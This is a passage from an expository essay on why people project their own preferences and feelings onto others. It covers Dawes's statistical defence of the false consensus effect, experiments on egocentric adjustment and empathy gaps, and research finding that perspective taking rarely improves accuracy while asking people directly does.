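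There were two arguments for calling this irrational. The first was that one's own choice is a single observation, which should count for little beside everything else one knows about people. The second was that if buyers and non-buyers give different estimates, at least one group must be wrong.

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can be wrong without reasoning badly. Suppose Joan wonders what share of people would rather get bad news by letter than face to face. She considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, so her best estimate is 50%. Then she considers her own preference, which is for a letter. A person picked at random would prefer a letter with probability 0.8 if the true share is 80%, and with probability 0.2 if it is 20%. Her own preference should therefore make her think 80% four times as likely as 20%. Applying the same correction to every possible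 share x gives a probability density of 2x, so the expected share is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. If she had preferred to hear the news in person, the same steps would have given 1/3.

If k of the n people observed made a given choice, the general formula for the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It gives 1/2 before anyone is observed, 2/3 after one person who prefers letters, 3/4 after two out of two, and 4/5 after three out of three. The first person moves the estimate by 17 points, the second by 8 and the third by 5, and each further person who agrees moves it by less.

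Two people can therefore disagree by 33 points and both be reasoning correctly. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of a woman who enjoys Ingmar Bergman's films and a fiancé who doesn't. She thinks the films are more popular than he does, and as long as neither knows the other's taste, each may be making the best use of the evidence. Dawes (1999) later explained more generally that what most people do is evidence about what one person will do and that, since correlation is symmetric, what one person does is also evidence about what most people do.

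One's own reaction is good evidence partly because most people are in the majority on most things. Krueger and Clement imagine four actors, two of whom 70% of filmgoers like and two of whom only 30% like. If the four tastes are independent, 65% of filmgoers will agree with the majority about at least three of the actors, and only 8% will disagree with it about at least three. Someone who doesn't know which group she is in should therefore bet that she is in the larger one.

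The economist Christoph Vanberg extends the argument to beliefs about beliefs in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (2019). In his example, a tourist in a strange country choosing between two unfamiliar foods prefers the look of one. He can reasonably guess that the next tourist will prefer it too, and that she will expect him to prefer it. In Vanberg's model, one of the foods is better, nobody knows which, and each tourist leans toward it with probability p. If p is 0.8, the chance that two tourists lean the same way is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

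Dawes's result depends on starting from ignorance. If Joan had already asked 98 people and found that 49 preferred a letter, adding her own preference would raise her estimate only from 50% to about 50.5%. Very few real judgments start from complete ignorance. Anyone who has been in a supermarket has some idea how often people buy detergent, yet the buyers' and non-buyers' estimates were 40 points apart, a larger gap than even complete ignorance would justify.

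### One's own choice against other people's

We can tell whether people reason as Dawes described, or simply assume that others are like them, by seeing how they use information about someone else. The choice of a person picked at random is exactly as good evidence about others as one's own choice. Krueger and Clement tested whether people treat it that way in a study of 97 students at Brown University. Each student said whether the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" was true of them, and estimated how many people would agree with it. A computer then showed the student the answer of another participant, supposedly drawn at random, and the student estimated again.

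In the second round, students who agreed with the statement gave estimates 21 points higher than students who didn't. Seeing that the other participant agreed made a difference of less than 10 points. When a student's answer differed from the other person's, the two answers should have cancelled out, but students who agreed while the other person disagreed estimated 59%, and those in the reverse position estimated 47%. The students knew that people project. When Krueger and Clement asked what the other participant would estimate, students expected that person's own answer to sway him about as much as theirs had swayed them.

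A student might have had some excuse, since she knew how she had understood the question and may have doubted that the computer was really drawing people at random. The results of another of the experiments are harder to excuse. In it, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many of the Stanford students had agreed. They then imagined meeting one student who had agreed, then three, then twenty who had all agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who wouldn't. After the twenty strangers, the gap was still 15 points, although by then a student's own choice, counted as one more observation, should have made a difference of about 4.5 points.

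The 20-point gap at the start is well inside the 33 points that Dawes's argument allows, so it isn't clear that these students initially gave their own choices too much weight. Their error was to keep relying on those choices as better evidence came in. They also learned very little from the strangers. Meeting one student who had agreed did not change the average estimate. People are slow to learn from single cases. When 97 other students did the same exercise with blue and red chips in an urn, three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50% after drawing one blue chip, when they should have raised it to 67%. People seem to learn readily from a single case only when it is their own choice.

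Krueger and Clement found that neither warnings nor feedback reduced people's tendency to project their own answers onto others. They gave 122 students forty statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and asked which were true of them and what percentage of adults would agree with each. Some students read an explanation of the bias beforehand, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both. On average, a student's own answers correlated 0.35 with her estimates but only 0.18 with the true percentages.

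Yet the same data support Dawes on one point. The students' estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth, but this fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, so the students would have done worse without projecting. They had no sense, however, of how far to trust projection. Students whose answers were much more typical of the population should have projected more than the others, but they projected to the same extent.

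### How far to move from the average

A simple illustrative model gives a rule for how much to rely on one's own reaction when predicting someone else's. Suppose people differ in how much sympathy they like to receive after bad news, and a score measures this preference. Joan's and Peter's scores have the same known mean, the same variance s², and correlation r. Joan knows her own score and wants to guess Peter's.

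She could start at the average and move some fraction w of the way towards her own score. Her expected squared error is then s²(1 + w² − 2wr). If w is 0, she guesses the average and the error is s². If w is 1, she assumes Peter is just like her and the error is 2s²(1 − r). The error is smallest when w equals r, where it is s²(1 − r²). Assuming Peter is just like her beats guessing the average only if r is more than one half.

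The table gives the typical size of the error, the square root of the expected squared error, when s is 10.

| Joan's guess about Peter | Expected squared error | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as her own score | 2s²(1 − r) | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| The average | s² | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The average, moved towards her own score by the fraction r | s²(1 − r²) | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Say the average score is 50 and Joan's is 70. If r is 0.8, she should guess 66 for Peter, and answering 70 would add little error. If r is 0.3, she should guess 56, and answering 70 is worse than ignoring her own feelings and guessing 50. Even guessing 56 reduces an error of 10 points by only half a point. Any positive weight w on her own score beats guessing the average as long as it is below 2r, so with r at 0.3 she can move anywhere up to 60% of the way from 50 towards 70.

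The model assumes that Joan knows the average, which Dawes's argument does not. With r at 0.3, plain projection does better than guessing the average if her estimate of the average is off by more than about 6.3 points. The correlation can also come from ignorance. In Vanberg's example, the two tourists are alike only because the same unknown fact, which food is better, influences both. Someone who knew that fact would learn nothing more about the second tourist from the first. If Joan knows the average for people like Peter, her own score helps only to the extent that she and Peter share something most pairs of people don't, such as a temperament, an upbringing or twenty years in the same office.

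People don't know the exact value of r for sympathy after bad news, but they can often tell when r is likely to be high. It is presumably close to 1 for whether a burn hurts and low for taste in music.

### Adjusting too little

People do move away from their own view when they judge someone else's. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps, stopping as soon as the result seems plausible as the other person's view.

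In their first study, 70 students read short stories about a man called Tom. In one, a friend recommends a comedian, and Tom either loves the show or finds the comedian arrogant and tedious, depending on the version. The students then heard a message Tom had left on someone's answering machine, saying that you had to see the comedian to believe how hilarious he was. Those who had read that Tom hated the show took this as sarcasm. Some students had to judge how the listener, who didn't know what Tom had thought of the show, would take it. The listener would hear the same words in the same flat voice either way, so the right answer did not depend on which version the student had read.

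Students rated the two versions of the stories on a scale from −1 (sincere) to +1 (sarcastic). The ratings differed by 1.13 when students judged what Tom meant and by 0.61 when they judged what the listener would think. They allowed for the listener's ignorance, but this reduced the difference by less than half.

If adjusting takes effort, people in a hurry should do less of it. In another study, Epley and colleagues gave some students three seconds to answer. Of these students, 66% expected the listener to hear sarcasm when they knew that Tom was being sarcastic, and 28% did when they knew that he was sincere. Among students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to say that the listener would disagree with them (about 1.0 seconds) than to say that the listener would agree (about 0.8 seconds).

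The chance to win a prize also made people's estimates more accurate. Students leaving a dining hall tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. Their average guess was 65%. Others, who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate, guessed 54%. In a separate test, tasters who didn't know which drink was which were right half the time. A study in which people nodded or shook their heads while answering gave weaker support, since neither of the separate comparisons reached significance.

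People adjusting from their own view toward someone else's may stop as soon as they reach a plausible guess. In one study, some students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. When the students knew that the email was sarcastic, the plausible range was 59% to 73% and the average estimate was 61%. When they knew that it was sincere, the range was 64% to 78% and the average estimate was 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students knew, but weighing their own view against the reader's ignorance should have put them nearer the middle. The groups were small, about twenty students each, but the result suggests continuing to adjust in the same direction after reaching a guess that seems reasonable.

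In these experiments time and money reduced the bias, whereas Krueger and Clement's warnings and feedback did not. This may be because Epley's students knew exactly how the other person's situation differed from their own, such as lacking a fact about Tom or having an unlabelled cup, and so knew which way to adjust. A student who likes poetry and is estimating how many other adults do has been told only that she probably overestimates how common her taste is.

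### Projecting one's present state

So far we have assumed that Joan knows her own reaction. But often she has to predict it, because she hasn't lost her job. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *Changing Places* that people judge another person's feelings in two steps. They estimate how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. An error in the first step carries over into the final judgment, even if the adjustment is perfect.

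People do seem to start with themselves when they think about someone else. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein had students read about three hikers in Alaska who had lost their food because of a bear, and 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In a later study, women put themselves in the place of a man with testicular cancer, and men in the place of a woman whose son had nearly died at birth. When asked whether they had been through something similar, about half the students thought of something. Their examples, which included a cheating boyfriend and a bad case of flu, suggest that people count even loosely related experiences as similar.

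Van Boven and Loewenstein then tested whether a passing bodily state affects the prediction. They offered people entering a campus gym a bottle of water for filling in a short survey, and randomly assigned them to do so either before exercising or after at least twenty minutes of exercise. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water, and asked whether hunger or thirst would be worse for them. Before exercise, 57% said thirst, compared with 88% after exercise, when people were hot and thirsty themselves. Asked about themselves in the same situation, 61% said thirst before exercise and 92% after. The share who thought the hikers would regret leaving water behind more than leaving food behind was 52% before exercise and 82% after. In a statistical model of the answers, being thirsty affected people's answers about the hikers only through their answers about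 themselves, as the theory of two judgments predicts.

The researchers didn't ask any hikers, so we can't tell which group was right. The thirsty group may well have been, since a lost hiker without water is in a state more like that of someone who has just come off a treadmill. But the experiment does show that people's answers depended on when they happened to be asked, which had nothing to do with the hikers. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) extended the finding in two further studies, in which people projected their thirst more when they had not been able to quench it.

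Loewenstein calls these errors empathy gaps. In a cold-hot gap, someone calm underestimates how much hunger, fear, pain or embarrassment would change what she wants. In a hot-cold gap, someone in such a state overestimates how long her wishes will last, like a hungry person who is sure that chocolate cake will still tempt her after a large meal. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which heroin addicts who had just had their maintenance dose placed less value on an extra dose to be received five days later than addicts who were about to have theirs. In terms of the earlier model, the correlation between a person's calm and frightened reactions can be lower than she supposes, so her calm reaction can be weaker evidence than she thinks of how she would react when frightened.

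The gap persists even though everyone has been hungry and full, calm and embarrassed, many times. In another of the experiments, some people were offered $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" before an audience, while others only imagined the offer. Both groups predicted what other people would do if they faced the same offer, and those who only imagined it overestimated other people's courage. "It just seems we don't learn about this," Loewenstein said in an interview for Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), and he thinks we make our worst mistakes when calm. If he is right, Joan's calm reflection that she would update her CV and start making calls is poor evidence of what Peter will manage this week.

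The effect can disappear when people judge someone they dislike. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth had students read a story about a political campaigner lost on a winter hike. Some read it indoors and others outside in the Michigan cold. The cold students were more likely to think that the campaigner would suffer most from cold, but only if he shared their politics. Not projecting their own state happened to remove an error here, but for a poor reason, since a person's politics don't affect how cold he gets.

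### The cherry pie problem

An old objection to judging others by oneself is that their preferences may differ from one's own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses it as the cherry pie problem in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* (2024). Suppose you love cherry pie, but a friend who is having a party loathes it and would rather have chocolate cake. If you give him what you would want at your own party, he gets cherry pie. The paper is mainly about how people come to care about others, but the objection applies just as well to prediction.

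The usual fix is to imagine being at the party with the friend's tastes. Schwitzgebel objects that this is needlessly complicated, since the rule "give people the dessert they prefer" leads you to chocolate cake without any imagining. It also makes the right answer harder to know, because you have to decide which of your desires, beliefs and traits to swap for your friend's, and then work out how the resulting person would react. Sometimes there may be no answer. He asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle. Too much about you would have to change for the question to have a definite answer, so it is better to find out what such dogs like.

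The statistical argument supports his point about the friend. Your own taste is a substitute for information about the other person's, so you should stop relying on it once you have that information. If your friend has told you that he wants chocolate cake, your feelings about cherry pie add no evidence. If you know nothing about him, your own taste is weak evidence, and what most guests choose is better evidence. For the poodle, there is no reason to think r is above zero for anything as specific as a treat, though it may be quite high for being cold or in pain.

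Imagination is still useful once you know someone's tastes. Your friend prefers chocolate cake, but he has just started a diet, his boss is coming, and his mother has offered to bake. To work out what he would want now, it is natural to imagine being in his situation and see which choice these considerations favor. Stueber thinks only re-enactment can make this sort of judgment about relevance. The rule "give people the dessert they prefer" probably owes something to projection too, since people know from their own case that it is pleasant to get what one likes. It is much safer to assume that others share this general feeling than that they share one's taste for pie.

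Schwitzgebel proposes starting from someone else. A person who knows what their sister would want can guess that other girls her age want the same. This makes statistical sense, because the only reason to use oneself as the sample is that one knows more about oneself than about anyone else. If the sister's preferences correlate more closely with a stranger's than one's own do, she is the better guide. He admits that this method has its own risks. One four-year-old's love of playing Clue doesn't prove that four-year-olds in general love it.

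### When the sample is unusual

John Wentworth's post *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind* (2025), on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that imagining himself in other people's place makes him disgusted or disappointed, though people often told him it would make him kinder. One of his examples is a comic video in which a woman with a nail in her forehead complains of a relentless pressure in her head. She is annoyed with the man beside her for wanting to pull the nail out when she only wants him to listen. Wentworth writes that in her place he would try to remove the nail right away.

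His other example comes from college, where he did most of the work on a group project in machine learning. His teammates were smart, but they had not studied the subject. In their place, he would have watched a lecture course before the semester began. He enjoyed their company when he didn't think about this, but a talk with the professor brought it to mind, and he was disappointed in them.

The best-known reply in the comments is that he had put his own character into another person's situation. One commenter wrote that imagining oneself physically in someone's position is not much use to an unusual person, who must first learn a good deal about other people's real psychology. The earlier model supports the comment. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.3. Someone who scores exactly 50 loses no accuracy by assuming that others are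 like her, since her score is the average. Someone who scores 70 will typically be off by 16.9 points if he assumes that others are like him, and by 11.3 if he guesses the average. Untypical people lose the most accuracy by projecting, and Krueger and Clement found that they project as much as anyone.

Wentworth answered that he notices the difference in values through empathy, and that those values are what disgust him. This is partly right. If he simulates his teammates, predicts that they will study over the summer, and learns that they didn't, he can infer from the failed prediction that they differ from him in some way, but not how. They may have lacked ambition, as he thinks, or they may have had jobs, harder courses, or a reasonable belief that a teammate who already knew machine learning would handle that part. He would have to ask them which it was.

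Others in the thread took his side. One rejected the comforting idea that everybody is doing the best they can, and argued that the woman in the video is simply a fool and Wentworth's reaction to her is right. Another said that most people have a problem like the nail, such as a repair they keep putting off or exercise they never take, and could fix it with modest effort. On this view, Wentworth reads people correctly, and those who feel tender towards them are ignoring the facts. This is a fair defence when the problem is as obvious as the nail. A third commenter thought the example misleading because it was so obvious. The people he remembered wanting sympathy instead of advice had all been much more reasonable than the woman in the video.

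Another commenter argued that a fuller understanding would dissolve the contempt. It is easy to be angry with a new calculator that won't work, the commenter wrote, but much harder once you see that it has no batteries. You still know that it doesn't work, but you stop expecting it to. In the same way, the commenter thought, Wentworth should keep asking what the woman is missing until he can see how he would leave the nail in too if he were missing it. The commenter's theory was that such negative feelings depend on mistaken expectations. A critic replied that a mother whose daughter dies after a long illness still grieves, even if every doctor had predicted the death and she expected it. The critic had also been angry about things he had predicted in writing.

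The critic's examples show that correct expectations don't always make people calm. Similarly, understanding someone correctly doesn't always lead to kindness. Wentworth could learn exactly why his teammates did so little and still think less of them. The reply about his character is strong on the question of whether he has understood them.

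## Experiments on reading other people's thoughts and feelings

Wentworth could have checked how well he understood his teammates by writing down what he thought was on their minds, asking them, and comparing his guesses with their answers. Psychologists have run such checks on strangers, friends and married couples since about 1990. They call the closeness of the match *empathic accuracy*.

### Scoring a guess

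The standard method comes from the American psychologist William Ickes. To test Joan and Peter, he would film them talking for a few minutes. Peter would then watch the recording alone, stop it wherever he remembered having a particular thought or feeling, and write it down. Joan would watch the same recording, pause at the same points, and write down what she believed Peter was thinking or feeling. Independent judges would compare her guesses with his reports. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, the judges gave 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content, and the researchers turned the total into a percentage of the points available. If Peter had written "I hope she doesn't offer me money", Joan would get 2 points for "he's afraid I'll offer him a loan", 1 for "he's embarrassed about money", and 0 for "he's angry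 with the firm".

The men in that study earned only about 20% of the points for guessing their partners' thoughts, although the couples rated their relationships at about 40 out of 45. Someone who made ten guesses, four similar to the actual thought and six wrong, would score 20%. That score is less bad than it sounds, because a person in conversation can be thinking almost anything and a sensible but wrong guess gets no points.

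The method treats Peter's report as the truth because nobody else can say what he was thinking. But he may have forgotten, or he may not want to admit that he was bored, so Joan's guess can be marked wrong even when it is correct.

Many experiments use quicker tests, in which people name the emotion in a photograph of a face or a pair of eyes. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* points out that Ickes's method, unlike these tests, covers thoughts as well as emotions and follows both as they change. The two kinds of test may not measure the same skill. In *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) had 101 people, some of them trained therapists, infer what four narrators had been thinking and feeling as they described a bad event. Skill at recognising emotional expressions predicted only the scores for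 guessing unspoken feelings from sound alone, and only weakly.

According to *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, some researchers now prefer "inferential accuracy" to "empathic accuracy" because "empathic" wrongly implies kindness. A poker player, for example, may read an opponent well in order to win his money.

### Insight into one person or knowledge of people

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach warned that a person can score well on such tests without any insight into the individual she is judging. Suppose Joan predicts, on a seven-point scale, how strongly Peter will agree with four statements. Most people's answers average 5, 6, 4 and 2, and Peter's are 4, 6, 5 and 2. If Joan knows nothing about Peter and writes down the averages, she misses by a mean of only half a point, and her guesses correlate 0.89 with his answers. She looks perceptive, but she has not predicted that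 Peter would be a point below average on the first statement and a point above on the third.

One way to test whether Joan understands Peter in particular is to score her guesses about him against someone else's answers too. If her guesses fit a stranger equally well, they reflect knowledge of people in general rather than of Peter. Cronbach also separated out habits in using the rating scale, because a judge who tends to give high ratings will score well with people who do the same. A judge who assumes that others resemble her will also score well when they do.

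Knowledge of a group does make guesses about its members more accurate, however. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people inferred the thoughts of several new mothers. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate than others, particularly when the mother's actual thought was also stereotypical. Joan will likewise guess better if she remembers that people who lose their jobs usually worry about money. Her only mistake would be to credit her success to what she felt on Peter's behalf.

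### Telling people to imagine the other's perspective

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view improves accuracy. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people and asked which group would do better, one told to put themselves in the other person's shoes or one given no such instruction. About 68% chose the group told to imagine, and 16% expected no difference. The researchers had also expected an improvement, and they ran 25 experiments partly because they kept looking for one.

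In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in 24 photographs of faces or bodies, chose words for the expression in 36 pairs of eyes, sorted 20 filmed smiles into real and fake, or decided whether ten people on video were lying. One group read an instruction to adopt the person's perspective "as if you were that person", and a control group did not.

Participants told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and took longer to answer, but they were slightly less accurate than the control group. In one experiment they named 17.4 of the 24 faces correctly, against 18.9 in the control group. Pooled over the fifteen experiments, the loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Results varied across experiments, and only four of the sixteen comparisons were statistically significant on their own. Three of these showed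 a loss, and the fourth, on the fake smiles, showed a gain. At spotting lies, both groups got just under half right, about what guessing would produce.

Perspective taking did reduce egocentrism. In four of the experiments, participants also read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those told to take her perspective gave lower estimates for the red container, where they knew the violin was. In one community sample, their average estimate for it was 20%, compared with 27% among the other participants.

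Eyal and colleagues also tried other instructions, including thinking hard, relying on intuition, consulting one's own feelings and copying the face in the picture. None of them significantly raised accuracy, and relying on intuition and consulting one's own feelings each lowered it in one experiment. The copying instruction bears on Lipps's view that people recognise emotions through imitation. Participants who copied the smiles judged 13.2 of 20 correctly, against 12.4 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But Lipps meant imitation that the observer does not notice, so his theory doesn't clearly predict that copying on purpose will help.

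A photograph gives a perspective taker very little information. In the next nine experiments, participants instead predicted the answers of someone they had met. Some pairs were strangers who had just talked briefly, and others were couples who had been together for an average of about 8.5 to 11 years, depending on the experiment. Participants guessed how much the other person would like 37 activities, such as bowling or doing the dishes, enjoy particular films, jokes, videos or works of art, or agree with 21 opinions. In the last experiment, business students played a manager and a boss in a performance appraisal and guessed each other's views. Participants told to imagine being the other person made slightly larger errors than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ reliably in the correlation between guesses and answers or in the number of exactly correct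 guesses.

Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. The average perspective taker therefore did worse than about 59% of the control group. The loss is small, and Eyal and colleagues could not explain it. But the interval makes it unlikely that the instruction usually helps with tasks like these.

Perspective takers were less confident than the control group in their answers about photographs of strangers and, if anything, slightly more confident in their answers about people they had met. Across all the experiments, there was no reliable difference in confidence. Both groups greatly overestimated how many of their answers about people they had met were right.

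People can become less egocentric without becoming more accurate. Eyal and colleagues explain that many earlier studies had chosen cases in which two people were known to see things differently, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. Relying less on one's own view is bound to help in such cases. Couples, by contrast, tend to agree, and in a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, spouses would have predicted each other better by simply giving their own answers. This fits the simple model of Joan and Peter, in which the best weight on one's own reaction equals the correlation between the two people. If someone already gives her own view no more than that weight, giving it less will make her guesses worse. In several of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues told another group to assume that their partner saw everything as they did. These participants projected much more than the control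 group but were not significantly less accurate.

The control group also had to guess what someone else thought, and probably did some imagining without being told to. The experiments therefore measure the effect of telling people to imagine harder, not the effect of imagining compared with ignoring the other person. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a politician who, by considering voters' perspectives before proposing a policy, might remember something she already knew about them. Perspective taking would then improve the policy without making her beliefs about voters more accurate.

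### Asking instead

In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining with perspective getting. They recruited 104 couples, together for ten years on average, and asked one partner in each to predict how strongly the other would agree with twenty statements. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, only the even-numbered ones, or only the odd-numbered ones. The partners then went to separate places, and the predictors guessed the answers on a seven-point scale.

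| What the predictor did | Average error in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about all the statements reduced the average error by 40%, while imagining increased it by 17%. The improvement from asking was to be expected, since the predictors had just heard their partners' opinions. They still got fewer than half of the answers exactly right, because they had to turn a remark like "I suppose so, mostly" into a number. Predictors who had asked about half of the statements were no better than the control group on the other half. This is partly because Hoch chose statements that were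 unrelated to one another, but people's opinions often are unrelated.

The predictors hardly noticed how much asking had helped. Those who had asked about everything rated their confidence no higher than the others did on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave only slightly higher estimates of how many answers they had got right. Eyal and colleagues compare them to students who have heard the answers from the teacher before an exam and still feel no surer of passing.

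In another experiment they describe, by Haotian Zhou, Elizabeth Majka and Epley, participants guessed how someone had felt about a series of emotional pictures, either by watching a video of the person's face or by looking at the pictures themselves. They were far more accurate when they saw the pictures, and they greatly overestimated how well they could read faces. No one told the participants who saw the pictures anything about the person's feelings, so they must have relied largely on their own reactions, which is the sort of simulation Goldman had in mind. Our own reactions can evidently be very good evidence of another person's feelings when we are exposed to the same thing and most people react to it alike. In the 25 experiments, by contrast, the instruction to imagine gave people nothing new to react to.

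*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this research, concludes that perspective taking and closer attention to people's behaviour are likely to raise accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that asking people directly helps more widely. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that asking also has limits, because people can lie and don't always know their own minds. Trying out another person's situation can also mislead, as when a sighted person walks around a room blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like.

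### Shared experience and shared feeling

In a 2010 study, Sara Hodges of the University of Oregon and her colleagues tested whether people are better at reading someone's thoughts and feelings when they have been through the same experience. Twenty new mothers appeared on video, and sixty women tried to infer what they were thinking and feeling. Twenty of the viewers had just had their first baby, twenty were pregnant for the first time, and twenty had never been mothers. The closer a viewer's experience was to that of the mothers on video, the more concern she expressed for them. When the mothers saw the responses, they also felt that viewers with closer experience had more empathy for them. But those viewers were no more accurate, and the ones who were new mothers projected their own experiences onto the women they were watching.

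With twenty women in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, ran four larger studies with about 800 American adults. Participants watched young women describe a real, painful experience, such as a partner's cheating or a parent's illness, and rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with each woman's own. Participants also said how familiar the experience was to them. People who reported more similar experience were less accurate in all four studies, although the researchers and about four in five of the participants they asked had expected familiarity to help. Across the four studies combined, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity was associated with a drop of 0.37 standard deviations in accuracy.

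These studies also compared the two kinds of perspective taking, imagining how one would feel oneself and imagining how the other person feels. Neither instruction made people more accurate than the other, or than no instruction. In one study, though, participants were slightly less accurate if they rated how they themselves would feel before rating the woman's feelings rather than after.

The last study tested whether personal distress could explain the result. People with similar experience felt more upset and overwhelmed by the videos, and viewers who felt this way were less accurate. People with similar experience also felt more compassion, which was associated with slightly better accuracy. Distress explained much, but not all, of the effect of similar experience. This fits the distinction between distress, which turns a viewer's attention to herself, and concern, which keeps it on the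 woman in the video.

The four studies don't show that similar experience caused the errors, since the researchers couldn't assign people to have had a cheating partner. Cronbach's point about scales also applies, because someone who tends to choose high numbers may report more familiarity, more distress and stronger emotions in the woman, and so appear inaccurate. But participants rated their concern on the same kind of scale, and those who reported more of it were more accurate, which counts against this explanation. Annenberg School for Communication's *Do Shared Life Experiences Make It Harder to Understand Others?* describes a later study in which 77 listeners rated a speaker's feelings throughout her story and then recalled the facts. According to the magazine Mindful, those who had been through something similar were worse at both tasks. This also counts against the scale explanation,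 since thinking about one's own story can explain forgetting the details of someone else's, but a tendency to choose high numbers can't.

These studies give reason to doubt the claim "I know exactly how you feel". But they all concerned unhappy stories or the strains of new motherhood, and participants could not ask questions, so they do not show that people who have suffered similarly are poor listeners. Such people may know better what to ask.

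### People who think they are empathetic

Psychologists often measure empathy by asking people to rate themselves on statements such as "I try to look at everybody's side of a disagreement". Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled studies that had given people both a questionnaire about understanding others and a test of it. The ratings explained only about 1% of the differences in test performance (a correlation of about 0.1), so of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would do better on the test about 53% of the time. Three further samples, totalling 2,376 people, gave much the same result. People's ratings of how often they take others' perspectives, and of how easily they catch others' emotions, had little relation to how well they recognised emotions or inferred thoughts.

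Self-reported empathy may predict accuracy poorly because people seldom find out when they have misread someone. If Joan leaves Peter's desk believing that he is frightened when he is relieved, he is unlikely to correct her. The tests may also be too narrow. If recognising expressions barely predicts following someone's thoughts through a conversation, we can hardly expect a general empathy questionnaire to predict both. But Eyal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.14 between people's accuracy and their confidence on the test they had just taken, so narrow tests can't be the whole explanation. Because questionnaires predict accuracy so poorly, studies that use them to measure empathy provide little evidence about whether empathetic people understand others better.

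*Trust your gut or think carefully?* (Ma-Kellams and Lerner, 2016) compared intuitive with systematic thinkers, mostly among working professionals. The science news site PsyPost reports that its four studies had over 900 participants in total. People who tended to think systematically were better at inferring the feelings of a partner they had just met face to face, and at reading emotions from pictures with few facial cues. In the final study, the researchers induced some participants to think systematically and others intuitively, and the systematic group was more accurate. Eyal and colleagues' participants also did worse in one experiment when told to follow their intuition, but being told to think hard didn't help them. Thinking carefully probably helps only when people have information to think about, such as what the partner has just said.

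### The double empathy problem

Accuracy may depend as much on the pair as on the ability of the person who guesses. Psychologists long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to an inability to read others. The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that non-autistic people are equally bad at reading autistic people, and called this the *double empathy problem*. *The social self* quotes his description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding" that can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. In the model of Joan and Peter, the correlation between two people is the same whichever of them is guessing, so if two very different people project onto each other, both will be misled.

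Milton based the proposal on his own experience, anecdotes and a small number of interviews, according to *Do you feel me?*, a paper on autism and empathic accuracy. Several experiments have since supported it. Non-autistic people have trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and they overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. Both autistic and non-autistic observers are better at predicting the movements of people in their own group. But in a study of photographed expressions, non-autistic observers recognised autistic people's emotions less well than non-autistic people's, and autistic observers were just as poor at recognising autistic people's emotions. If mismatch were the whole explanation, autistic observers should have done better. Some autistic expressions may be hard for anyone to read from a photograph.

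In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues told a story to one person, who told it to the next, and so on down a chain. The 72 adults were in chains that were all autistic, all non-autistic, or alternating between the two. The autistic chains kept as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost them faster. People in mixed chains also felt less rapport with their partners.

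The result is less certain than it looks, because the main analysis treated the 72 people's scores as independent even though they came from only a handful of chains. A person can pass on only what she has heard, so one forgetful person early in a chain lowers the score of everybody after her.

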